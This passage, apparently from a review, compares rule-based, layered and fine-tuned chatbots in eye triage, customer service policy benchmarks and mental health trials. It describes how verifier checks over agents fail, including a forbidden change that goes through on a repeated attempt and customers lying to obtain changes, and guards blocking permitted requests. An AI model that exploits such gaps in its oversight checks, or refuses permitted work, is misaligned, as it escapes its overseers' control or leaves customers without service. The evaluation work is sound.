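| GPT-5.5 | 75.1% | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 with the 70 rules in its prompt | 67.7% | 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.1% | 32 |

Before training, the model was only 6 percentage points better than a program that always answers "routine", and it missed nearly all the emergencies. Training mainly taught it what to ask. One caller reported floaters after a gas bubble in the eye had gone away. The untrained model never asked about recent surgery and rated the case urgent. The trained model asked, learned the caller had recently had a procedure for a detached retina, and recognized the emergency.

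GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, did about as well without seeing the rules as the trained model did. When the 70 rules were added to its prompt, its agreement fell by 7.4 points, although the test is too small to reliably detect differences below about 10 points. In the counseling study, by contrast, supplying the script worked best. The counseling prompt laid out a path for the model to follow, whereas the triage table lists conclusions, so the model has to work out which questions will reveal the relevant symptoms.

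Even the best result in the test missed 9 of the 42 emergencies. The two training runs used the same method and data but differed by four emergencies, so a hospital would have to test each newly trained version.

The reference labels favor the trained model. Wang and colleagues expanded the rules after studying the 201 test cases, used the same cases to choose among versions of the model, and settled disputed labels themselves, so they describe the scores as measuring agreement with their policy, not clinical accuracy. On 40 outside cases with labels reviewed by experts, GPT-5.5 agreed with the labels 82.5% of the time and an earlier version of the trained model 62.5%. Always answering "emergent" would have scored 57.5%. With so few cases, the difference between the models could be due to chance. The cases also gave all the information at once, so they did not test how well the models ask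 questions.

Nobody tested a layered triage system that used the full table. The closest test used a diagnostic program that extracted up to 25 kinds of fact from the text and applied 39 of the rules as code. In a test on an earlier version of the trained model, the program's triage level differed from the reference in 72 of the 201 cases. Wang and colleagues traced 33 of these to errors in extracting the facts and 39 to shortcomings in the rules. The trained model had given the reference level in 29 of the 33 extraction cases but in only 19 of the 39 rule cases. In the extraction cases, as with the faulty judge, correct code reached wrong conclusions because the text had been misread. The program was deliberately incomplete, so a complete layered system should do better.

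In another experiment, the researchers trained a model further by rewarding it mainly for stating the right level. It ended 80 of the 201 conversations without stating a level, and its agreement fell to 45.3%. Part of the drop may have other causes, because this model started from different weights and the reward had other components. Still, a rule layer could have caught this failure every time, since code can detect a missing level and pass the call to a nurse.

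The evaluation software had also hidden the failure at first. In earlier tests, it read each caller's full case file, which the model could not see, and silently replaced the model's level with its own whenever the two differed. This happened in 19 to 44 cases per run. Wang and colleagues turned off these replacements for the results in the table. A rule layer that corrects a model's output also needs to keep the original so that people can tell how well the model is working.

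### Stored answers to known questions

In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared rule-based, fine-tuned and mixed versions of a chatbot about the civil rights movement in South Carolina. The rule-based version returns stored answers with their sources. They made the fine-tuned version by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the papers of the newspaper publisher John Henry McCray and then on 2,000 general questions and answers. The mixed version uses SafeGenChat, the risk-based router, to choose between the stored answers and a standard Llama model that was not trained on McCray's papers.

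All the versions answered the same 50 factual questions, and six automatic measures compared their replies with reference answers. The rule-based version came closest to the references, followed by the mixed version, the fine-tuned model, and two Llama models that had not learned from the papers. On ten questions of interpretation, the rule-based and mixed versions again scored well, but the fine-tuned model scored lower than the standard one.

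This ranking is weak evidence of how the designs would handle new questions, because the researchers had trained the rule-based version on the test questions. It only had to recognize each question and return its stored answer. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule-based and mixed versions work well for questions that experts have already answered but do not support open-ended exploration of the archive.

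The test was also unfavorable to the router. The router is meant to let the language model answer questions that have no stored answer, but every test question had one. Whenever the router sent the model's draft, it did so instead of sending an expert's answer to the same question. A fairer test would mix questions that have stored answers with questions that don't, and count how often each version gave a correct answer, a wrong one or none.

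The automatic measures give higher scores to replies worded like the reference answer, which is only loosely related to whether they are correct. The standard Llama model often wrote several sentences where the reference had a few words, so even a correct reply would score poorly. For the questions of interpretation, the references were short versions of answers that historians had combined from several experts. One question was whether McCray needed to organize the Progressive Democratic Party, which gave Black South Carolinians a way into politics. An expert scored the short answer 3 for accuracy and 1 for comprehensiveness, compared with 5 and 4 for a longer version. A chatbot that gave the longer, better answer could therefore have received a lower automatic score than one that gave the short answer.

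### How length, model strength and the judge interact

A layered system needs a more accurate judge as the protocol gets longer. Suppose the judge misreads 0.7% of answers, and each misreading changes the final decision. A 96-question interview would then reach the right decision 51% of the time, about the same as the model that applied all the rules itself. The perfect score in the intake experiment was possible only because the judge almost never made a mistake that mattered on those artificial answers. The judge in the robotics camp chatbot was much less accurate with answers from real children.

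Not every mistake changes the outcome, and the program can ask again or bring in a person when an answer is unclear. Neither precaution helps when the judge is confident and wrong, so it makes sense to take the most care with judgments where a mistake would have the worst consequences. In the triage system built by Handschuh and colleagues, the rules send judgments about emergency signs, which need more care, to a stronger model and the rest to a cheaper one.

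Stronger models reduce the need for layers on short protocols. GPT-4o followed the counseling script nearly as closely as the rule-based chatbot, and a reasoning model applied up to 48 rules with hardly any errors. Newer models will probably manage longer protocols, so the break-even point will probably not stay at 64 questions. But stronger models can serve as better judges, which would improve the layered systems too.

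Fine-tuning gave a small model much of a larger model's performance in eye triage, but it did not make models follow a protocol completely. The fine-tuned counselor skipped 30% of its questions, and the triage model missed 13 of 42 emergencies. A developer could put either model inside a program that holds the list of questions and ensures that the chatbot asks every required one. Fine-tuning could still help the model understand the answers. None of these experiments tested that combination.

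## Experiments on enforcing company policy in customer service

A customer service agent is a chatbot that can also book flights, cancel orders and pay refunds by calling functions in the company's software. The company gives it a written policy, and customers often ask for things that the policy forbids. Researchers have used one shared benchmark to test several ways of enforcing such policies, so their results are easier to compare than most results on safety filters.

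### How τ²-bench scores an agent

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates an airline, an online shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, following a written scenario. The agent has the policy in its prompt and can call functions that look up or change the company's records.

The airline's policy, for example, allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason. Before any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. The booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent can use it to cancel any booking. In the phone company's tasks, many repairs happen on the customer's phone, so the agent has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, for instance, and wait to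 hear what happened.

A run succeeds if it ends in the right state, which usually means that the records are correct and the customer has received any required information. Because a company wants the same request to turn out right every time, the benchmark also measures consistency. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of c. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. With four runs per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks that succeeded every time, so a task that succeeded in three runs out of four adds nothing to it.

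Without added controls, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 64% of airline runs and had a pass^4 of 0.46. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, pass^4 would have been only 0.17, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

A failed run does not always mean that the agent broke the policy, since refusing a permitted change is also a failure. A run can also fail because the simulated customer makes a mistake. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand and found customer mistakes that made success impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of phone company conversations.

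### PolicyGuide, a verifier with a map of the policy

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) adds a judge model, called a verifier, to an ordinary agent.

1. Before any conversation, GPT-5.4 turns the written policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition that shows when it is complete. The airline's graph has 158 steps. Code checks the structure of the graph, and the researchers compared each graph with the policy by hand.
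2. Whenever the customer sends a message, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy, the graph and a stored record of how far each request has got.
3. The verifier moves forward from the stored position and stops at the first incomplete step. It accepts facts about eligibility only if the company's records confirm them, but takes the customer's choices and consent from the conversation.
4. It writes an instruction for the agent, such as to ask for the customer's user ID. Code stores the new position and a list of the changes that the agent may now make.
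5. The agent replies or acts. If it attempts a change that is not on the list, code removes the attempt and calls the verifier again.

GPT-5.4 served as both agent and verifier in the main test.

| Business | Pass^1, agent alone | Pass^1, with PolicyGuide | Pass^4, agent alone | Pass^4, with PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Shop | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
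| Phone company | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Nearly all the gain came from the airline and the phone company, and the small difference for the shop could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues attribute the phone company's large gain to its policy, in which 27 of 50 rules require steps in a particular order. Only 2 of the airline's 43 rules and 1 of the shop's 28 do.

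The phone company result may also be partly due to a weak baseline. GPT-5.4 alone succeeded in 38% of those runs, whereas Barres and colleagues measured 49% in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model. An agent with better settings might have made fewer errors for the verifier to correct.

Putting the graph in the agent's prompt and leaving the agent to follow it unaided raised pass^4 only from 0.25 to 0.33 on 40 of the phone company's tasks, and lowered it from 0.58 to 0.35 on 40 shop tasks. On the phone company's tasks, a verifier that had the written policy but no graph reached only 0.35, while the full system reached 0.68. The improvement there depended on combining the graph with a separate model that tracked progress.

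### Why 0.62 is not a guarantee

With PolicyGuide, 70 of the phone company's 114 tasks succeeded in all four runs. Some successful runs still broke the rules. Kang and colleagues checked 160 of the phone company runs for required steps such as identifying the customer, diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, and getting consent. Of these runs, 142 ended in the right state, but only 90 had also followed every required step in order. Without PolicyGuide, 79 ended in the right state and 28 had followed every step.

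In the version tested, the code that blocks changes without the verifier's approval works only once between customer messages. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it also lets the agent make a forbidden change by trying it again. The researchers forced such a repeat at 13 saved points in earlier conversations, and all 13 went through. A permanent block would ensure that every change had the verifier's approval, though the verifier could still approve the wrong change. Kang and colleagues describe PolicyGuide as "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee".

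In 20 airline tasks, simulated customers lied to obtain changes they were not entitled to. They succeeded in 20% of runs against the agent alone and about 9% against the agent with PolicyGuide. With PolicyGuide, the average shop conversation took 194 seconds, up from 35, and the verifier added $0.34 to its cost.

### Checking each action before it happens

The same three researchers had earlier built a simpler system, *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which calls the verifier only when the agent is about to change a record. The verifier reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for that kind of change, then either approves the change or blocks it and sends the agent a message listing what is missing.

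One experiment compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which uses a language model to turn the policy into ordinary code beforehand. In the version tested, ToolGuard's code receives the arguments of the proposed call, such as a booking number and a payment method, and can look up records, but it cannot read the conversation. The table gives pass^4 on the airline tasks, including the later results for PolicyGuide. In each case, the verifier was the same model as the agent.

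| Agent | Alone | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of control system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a control system scored higher than GPT-5.4 with any of the three, and PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide improved Claude's score slightly.

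ToolGuard made Claude worse because it blocked too much. Of the 26 tasks that called for a permitted change, Claude completed 13 in all four runs on its own, but only 5 with ToolGuard. ToolGuard's fixed error messages often led agents to retry blindly, whereas PolicyGuard's messages named the missing step.

PolicyGuard did best on the 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse. All three agents succeeded in every run of these tasks. If each task counts as one independent test, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 12%. The verifier also made two mistakes that did not lower the score. In one, the verifier, a language model, accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held enough to cover a $192 fare difference. The booking software, which is ordinary code, rejected the payment because the card's recorded balance was too low.

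PolicyGuard hardly helped with the phone company's tasks, where pass^4 rose from 0.19 to 0.20. Many mistakes there happen before the agent changes any record, for example when it tells a customer to reset the phone's settings without first checking the SIM card. PolicyGuard's check runs only before record changes, which is too late to prevent these mistakes.

### A refund that needs the customer's consent

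Suppose a customer of the online shop wants to return an order of a lamp and a kettle. The policy allows the return if the shop has delivered the order. The refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has, and the customer must confirm the list of items. The agent offers to take back both items and refund $80 to the gift card, and asks whether to go ahead.

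One customer answers, "Yes, please do." Another answers, "Just the lamp. How long will it take?" In both cases the agent submits the same request, which contains the order number, both items and the gift card.

A code check like ToolGuard's can confirm that the order has arrived, that it contains both items and that the gift card belongs to the customer. It approves both requests, so the second customer's kettle is returned too. More complex code would not help, because the two requests and the two records are identical. Kang and colleagues prove that if the same call is allowed after one conversation and forbidden after another, any check that examines only the proposed call must get at least one of the cases wrong.

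PolicyGuard's verifier can read the two answers and should block the second request. But it has to interpret them, and it can make mistakes in both directions. If the second customer had written "OK, got it", the verifier might have mistaken an acknowledgment for consent. In the airline tests, a Gemini verifier made the opposite mistake when it rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". That task succeeded in one run out of four with PolicyGuard and in all four without it. Like other systems that check only actions, PolicyGuard does not check what the agent promises the customer.

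PolicyGuide would probably act earlier, by instructing the agent to agree on the list of items before it requests anything. It still relies on a model to recognize consent. If PolicyGuide blocked the agent's first attempt, an immediate second attempt would go through.

The shop could use a fixed confirmation step, as in the bank transfer example, so that it doesn't have to work out what "just the lamp" was meant to change. Its program could display the items and the amount with a "Confirm" button, and pay only after the customer clicks it. On the phone, it could read out the details and ask the customer to press 1. A customer can still confirm without reading or listening carefully.

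### Executing rules instead of requesting them

The button is an example of the approach that Qi and colleagues recommend in *LLM-as-Code*, in which a program executes the rules and calls a language model only where the task needs judgment. They separate work that has one correct result, such as repeating a step, keeping steps in order or choosing a branch, from work that does not, such as understanding a message or writing a summary. A language model produces everything by sampling, including its decisions about what to do next, so any of those decisions can be wrong. Better prompts and stronger models make mistakes rarer, but even rare mistakes add up over a long task. Adding rules to the prompt can make matters worse, because the rules compete for the model's attention.

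One test of moving control into code used OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, rather than customer service tasks. An agent built this way from Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of the tasks in 15 steps, while another agent using the same model completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents may have differed in other ways too, so the gain might not come entirely from this change.

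*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, using policies for τ²-bench written in the formal language Lean and a program that checks every function call against them. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights, made at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. When the program reported the broken rule to the agent, the success rate did not change significantly. The check prevents forbidden calls by design, but only as the Lean policies define them.

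The argument is weaker where a rule depends on what a customer meant. The airline's records show the booking time, the ticket class and whether the airline canceled the flight, which settles three of its four grounds for cancellation. The fourth depends on the customer's reason, since the insurance covers only health and weather. A program can reliably apply the rule "insured and health reason, so cancel", but something first has to decide whether the customer gave a health reason. "I've got the flu" is easy to classify. A person would easily see that "I'm sick of this whole trip" is not a health reason, but an unreliable model might label it as one, and the program would then follow the rule, cancel the booking and pay the refund. "My daughter has a fever" is hard for anyone to classify, because the policy does not specify whose health counts.

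Kang and colleagues' classification of the shop's policy gives a rough idea of how common such conditions are. Of the policy's 28 rules, 14 can be checked from the records alone, 13 from the conversation alone, and one requires both. The count somewhat overstates the need for interpretation, because a few of the conversation rules concern the agent's own conduct, such as the limit of one function call per turn, which code can easily enforce.

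Qi and colleagues allow for judgments of meaning by letting a program ask the model a question and branch on the answer. They limit their claim to workflows with a known structure, and within that limit their argument is sound. However, whether the model has understood the answer still has to be assessed by measuring failure rates, as with the faulty judge in the telephone triage test.

Turning the written policy into rules can also introduce errors. Kang and colleagues audited the checklist that GPT-5.4 had generated for PolicyGuard and found that it fully captured 34 of the airline's 43 rules. It omitted the ban on changing cabin class after the customer has flown part of the trip, and it gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of four. PolicyGuard's verifier also has the original policy, so it may notice such mistakes. A program that had only the faulty rule would charge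 all of those customers for the fourth bag. Testing helps, but *NOMOS* (2026) notes that when a language model writes the tests for the generated code, as in one system for the airline policy, passing them shows only that the code works in the cases they cover.

### Training the policy into a model

The alternative is to fine-tune the agent to follow the policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, tried this mainly to avoid sending a long policy with every request. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on examples of correctly handled requests, replacing the policy in the prompt with a short identifier. In a second version, they first trained the model on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and simulated cases that applied its more complicated conditions.

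They tested the models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with each conversation reduced to a single complete request. The model succeeded in 31 of 115 tasks (27.0%) with the policy in its prompt, 27 (23.5%) after training on examples alone and 33 (28.7%) after the fuller training. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences could easily be chance. At best, training replaced the written policy without lowering the success rate, but the model remained unreliable.

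On artificial policies, the effect of training depended on how well the model could already follow written instructions. At the hardest level, the older Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 1% of tasks with the policy in its prompt and 85% after the fuller training with 30,000 examples. Qwen3-32B fell from 53% to 47%.

A trained policy is also hard to change. When Liu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3-32B new rules that overrode part of the policy it had learned, its success rate was 25%. When they replaced the whole policy, the rate was 5%. The untrained model, with the policy in its prompt, scored 53% on both tests. An airline that changed its baggage allowance would therefore probably have to retrain the model, whereas in a layered system it could edit the rule and test the change.

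There appears to be no matched comparison between an agent with the policy trained into it and an agent with controls such as PolicyGuide. The 28.7% success rate cannot be used for this comparison because it comes from a smaller, older model tested on single requests instead of conversations, with one run per task instead of four. Even scores on τ²-bench may not be comparable with each other, since *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the benchmark's latest release corrected more than 75 airline and shop tasks.

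In the closest experiment, *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a guard model instead of the agent. It trained the guard to recognize function calls that break a policy, using examples run in simulated environments. Compared with an agent that only had the policy in its prompt, the system with the guard let 40% to 44% fewer attacks succeed and rejected fewer harmless requests.

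## Trials and reviews of mental health chatbots

The policy experiments used language models to simulate customers. For mental health chatbots, researchers have run trials of scripted, layered and fine-tuned designs with real people. Some users will be suicidal, so designers also have to decide whether a language model should answer messages about suicide at all, a problem that doesn't arise with refunds.

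### Woebot with and without generated replies

Woebot was an app that led users through short scripted conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Its maker, Woebot Health, also built an experimental version in which a language model wrote some of the replies. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a two-week trial that began in October 2023, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. They randomly assigned 160 US adults, 81 to the generative version and 79 to the scripted one.

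Both versions asked about the user's mood. If it was low, the chatbot asked what was wrong and helped the user challenge a negative thought. If it was good, the chatbot asked the user to name three things they were grateful for. The generative version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for most tasks and had several checks around the language model.

1. A classifier looks for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a mention of having recently done so. If it finds one, the program does not send the message to the language model and offers the user a list of helplines.
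2. Another classifier checks that the message is on topic. The program steers the user back after gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions".
3. The language model receives the message along with a few rules that clinicians helped write. It must not diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words.
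4. A content filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, checks both the prompt and the draft for hate, sexual violence and self-harm.
5. Ordinary code checks that the draft has the required format and contains no word from a banned list.

The program never sends the model a message that the first classifier has flagged, so the model can't answer it. The program also guarantees that no generated reply contains a banned word. Everything else depends on how well the classifiers recognize danger and the model follows its instructions.

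The first classifier flagged at least one message from about a quarter of the people using the generative version and a sixth of those using the rule-based one. This happened even though the trial had excluded anyone with a suicide plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. Campellone and colleagues don't report how many of these flags were correct, or how many dangerous messages the classifier missed.

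After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies. A reply failed if it gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. None failed, but the team noted four undesired replies. Three were in Spanish, all sent in one session to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were hungover. The chatbot replied that the usual cause is too much alcohol, which can mean "having a good time and creating memories."

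A list of banned words can't catch the reply about the hangover, because every word in it is harmless. The reply might suit someone who had just been to a wedding, but it could hurt someone trying to stop drinking. The model had too little information about the user to distinguish the two cases, and it could have generated a question to find out.

The generative version was better at understanding users. Each version described the user's problem back to them and asked whether it had understood. Users agreed in 286 of 292 cases (98%) with the generative version and 178 of 258 (69%) with the rule-based one. A rule-based program has to fit the problem into a category, whereas a language model can paraphrase it. When one user wrote that the day had been stressful and they were depressed, the model replied that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down. A paraphrase this close to the user's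 own words is easy to agree with, so the 98% figure may overstate how much the model understood.

The generative version paraphrased better, but users were about as satisfied with it as with the rule-based version (average scores of 23.5 and 24.0 points) and reported an equally strong bond with both. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, and it did not measure whether symptoms improved.

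### How much 2,207 clean replies can prove

By the rule of three, 2,207 replies without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.14% per reply. But the replies went to only 81 people, about 27 each, and bad replies are likely to cluster in the same person's conversations. Three of the four undesired replies went to the same user. If each user counts as one test, the result is compatible with a failure for up to 3.7% of users.

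The review also covered only the four kinds of failure the team had defined. If the first classifier had missed a suicidal message and the model had answered with a bland expression of sympathy, the reply would have passed. Campellone and colleagues conclude that no safety-related "hallucination" occurred, but the four checks cannot establish that. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about what counts as a failure, since its results count the Spanish replies as passes while its discussion of limitations calls them a "guardrail break".

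All the authors worked for Woebot Health, and members of the study team judged the company's own product. Outside reviewers might have judged a reply like the one on hangovers more strictly.

The trial can't show how much the layers contributed either. No group used the language model without the checks, and the paper does not report how many drafts the checks blocked. The clean record might be due to the checks, to the instructions in the prompt, or to exercises so narrow that the model had little chance to go wrong. Campellone and colleagues suggest a follow-up study to measure the effect of each layer. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and a current one would probably follow the same instructions better.

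Most of the generative version's messages were probably still scripted, since its users had an average of 267 exchanges with the chatbot, about ten times the number of generated replies. Woebot Health tested this version only as an investigational product, so its performance with a larger public is unknown. The company discontinued the Woebot app in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) reports that the commercial app appears to have relied on scripts until it was discontinued.

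### Therabot, a fine-tuned chatbot under supervision

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, generates all its replies with a language model. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that its developers fine-tuned Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B on transcripts of therapy sessions that experts had selected. Users can raise any subject. For each reply, the program sends the model the user's latest message, the earlier conversation and a prompt.

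Therabot combines end-to-end fine-tuning with a separate classifier that looks for signs of a crisis. Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that an alarm brings up a flashing button that connects the user to emergency services or a crisis line. A member of staff also calls or texts the user. Therabot continues to write its own replies after the alarm.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* is an independent summary of the Therabot trial. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot for four weeks and could keep using it for another four.

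After four weeks, average scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. A fall of 5 points is generally considered meaningful for a patient. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. But people on a waiting list know they are not getting help, so part of the difference may come from expectations and attention. Golden and Aboujaoude add that participants rated their own symptoms and that nobody has independently repeated the trial. The trial also had no group using a scripted chatbot, so it can't show whether generated conversation worked better than a script would have.

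Staff had to step in fairly often. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a brief from the developers' own research center, reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. Staff also corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. The safety concerns arose even though, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the trial had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis.

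Accounts differ on when staff read Therabot's replies. Golden and Aboujaoude write that clinicians reviewed every message before it was sent, which would mean that the 13 replies never reached participants. The Mental Elf and Hepburn both describe staff reviewing replies after Therabot had sent them and contacting participants to correct mistakes. The second account is more plausible, because participants wouldn't have needed corrections to messages they hadn't seen. The 13 replies therefore probably reached participants before staff caught them.

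| | Generative Woebot | Therabot |
|---|---|---|
| People using it | 81 | 106 |
| Comparison group | 79 with the rule-based version | 104 on a waiting list |
| Length | 2 weeks | 4 weeks, then 4 without prompts |
| What the model writes | Some replies within set exercises | The whole conversation |
| After a crisis alarm | The model does not receive the message | The model keeps replying and staff make contact |
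| Generated replies | 2,207 | About 26,000 (estimate) |
| Faults recorded | No failures, 4 undesired replies | 13 corrections |

About 95% of the 106 people used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If Therabot sent one reply to each message, 13 corrections is a rate of one in 2,000, or 0.05%. The Woebot trial was too small to rule out the same rate. If its generated replies had failed independently at 0.05%, the chance of finding no failures among 2,207 would have been about one in three. The two teams also counted different things. Woebot's reviewers applied four fixed criteria to every reply, while Therabot's staff recorded the replies they thought needed correcting.

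Woebot looks safer if we count people instead of replies. If the 13 corrections went to 13 different people, 12% of Therabot's users received an inappropriate reply, compared with none of Woebot's 81 users by its own criteria, and that gap is too large to be chance. But each Therabot user received roughly ten times as many generated replies as each Woebot user, so Woebot's script may have protected people mainly by leaving less for the model to write. This is an advantage of a layered design even if each generated reply is no safer than Therabot's. However, Woebot's users couldn't talk as freely.

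The Therabot trial tested a chatbot and its staff together, so it doesn't show how safe the fine-tuned model would be on its own. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that generative chatbots can become dangerous in a crisis without clinicians overseeing them. In July 2026 Therabot was still in beta testing, and several more trials were finishing or about to start. Jacobson, who leads its development, and his colleague Michael Heinz have founded a company to release it.

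### What the chatbot does after an alarm

Woebot and Therabot have opposite fallbacks for dangerous messages. Woebot's program handles the message instead of the model and offers helplines. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a similar student support chatbot, which uses Rasa to detect high-risk subjects and answers them with fixed texts instead of ChatGPT. Another chatbot, Clare R, goes further and blocks the user from continuing in the app. Jacobson told Hepburn that Therabot keeps talking because ending the conversation could have serious consequences for someone who refuses other help.

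*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites a case in which safety controls harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Inadequate crisis detection was a more common concern, and 21 of the 27 studies reported it as a problem.

A designer can combine a fixed response with a continuing conversation. Therabot's emergency button is scripted, so once the classifier raises an alarm, the user gets a working link to help whatever the model writes next. The model could still write something harmful beside the button. Woebot's design prevents this after an alarm, but a distressed person may feel dismissed. None of these trials compared the two responses.

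The right fallback also depends on how often the safety classifier raises false alarms. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot from their company, Spring Health, with 125 people for two weeks. They set its safety classifier to catch as much as possible, and it flagged 10 of the 125. Clinicians read each flagged conversation within two hours and decided that none needed a phone call. Some users, for example, had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or the loss of someone close. The false alarms took up only some of the clinicians' time, but if the chatbot had ended every flagged conversation, ten people would have lost its support unnecessarily.

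The pilot excluded anyone who had recently had thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a real emergency. Researchers have good ethical reasons to keep people at high risk out of early trials. But this means the trials provide the least evidence about emergency messages, which are the most important to handle correctly, and designers have to test those with simulated users.

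Scripts also help when a chatbot screens people for risk. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which includes a question about suicidal thoughts, were validated with fixed wording, order and answer choices. If a language model rephrases or reorders the questions, people may answer differently, and their scores may no longer mean the same thing. A program can avoid this by showing the questions verbatim and offering the standard answers as buttons.

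### The claim that layered designs did better

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots. Developers fine-tuned a model in 12 of the studies and relied on instructions in the prompt in 9. Fewer studies used layered systems with filters, risk classifiers or rules around the model, and the review cites five. These categories overlap. Therabot, for example, had a fine-tuned model, a prompt and a crisis classifier.

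The review concludes that approaches combining several safeguards "appeared to consistently outperform simpler safety architectures". It found the most visible failures in chatbots that relied mainly on prompts. One of these chatbots, HopeBot, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to administer the PHQ-9. When testers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it gave general reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care. Another cited articles that did not exist.

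These examples show that a prompt alone was not enough for those models, but they don't support the wider ranking. The 21 studies used different models, users and tests, and many of the chatbots were early prototypes. Testers found HopeBot's failure because they sent it suicidal messages. A chatbot that was never tested this way could have the same fault and still appear safer.

Only two of the 21 studies, the Woebot and Therabot trials, formally monitored harmful events, and none defined what counted as one, so comparing recorded failures is almost meaningless. Therabot had 13 recorded corrections because staff were reading its replies. A chatbot that gave just as much medical advice with nobody reading its replies would have no recorded corrections, and could look safer than Therabot only because its team monitored it less carefully.

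The review also groups software layers with crisis procedures and human oversight. If chatbots with all three did better, the reason might be the clinicians reading the conversations. The comparison with prompts also doesn't establish whether layers are safer than fine-tuning, since Therabot uses both. The review gives a sound theoretical reason to want more than training, because users can write things the model was not trained to handle, but classifiers have the same limitation.

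Some of the review's technical details are also unreliable. It describes the generative Woebot as built on the Ada-002 model, but the trial used that model only to detect off-topic messages.

### How Wysa and Limbic combine rules and generation

Wysa, another mental health app, began as a rule-based chatbot and later added a language model. Golden and Aboujaoude quote Wysa's description of the combined system as "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework". That phrase could describe a script that calls a model for a single sentence or a router that hands most of the conversation to a model, and the router would leave much more text unchecked.

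In MIT Solve's *AI Coach for Mental Resilience*, Wysa says that its software detects signs of self-harm or suicidal thoughts, then offers safety plans, calming exercises and a handover to a helpline. Organizations that use Wysa can change where it sends people. Approved content can make each of these steps predictable, but the software can still miss a message that should trigger the handover.

Limbic, a company whose products the British health service uses, puts its own software between the user and a general language model. Limbic's *Our Science* explains that this "Limbic Layer" processes every message. If a user seems at risk, it can refer them to a person instead of letting the model respond. Otherwise it adds clinical information and instructions for the model, then screens the reply. This is much like Woebot's pipeline, but the software that interprets the user has a stronger role.

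The company says these constraints make the model's replies "extremely reliable". But the layer includes probabilistic machine learning models, so it cannot guarantee reliable replies. In a preliminary evaluation that Olisaeloka and colleagues describe, clinicians rated the system higher for overall performance and its relationship with the user when it included the layer. Those ratings suggest the layer improved the conversation, but they don't measure how many unsafe replies it stopped. When Limbic's chatbot supported patients in group therapy, clinicians also supervised it and monitored the conversations.

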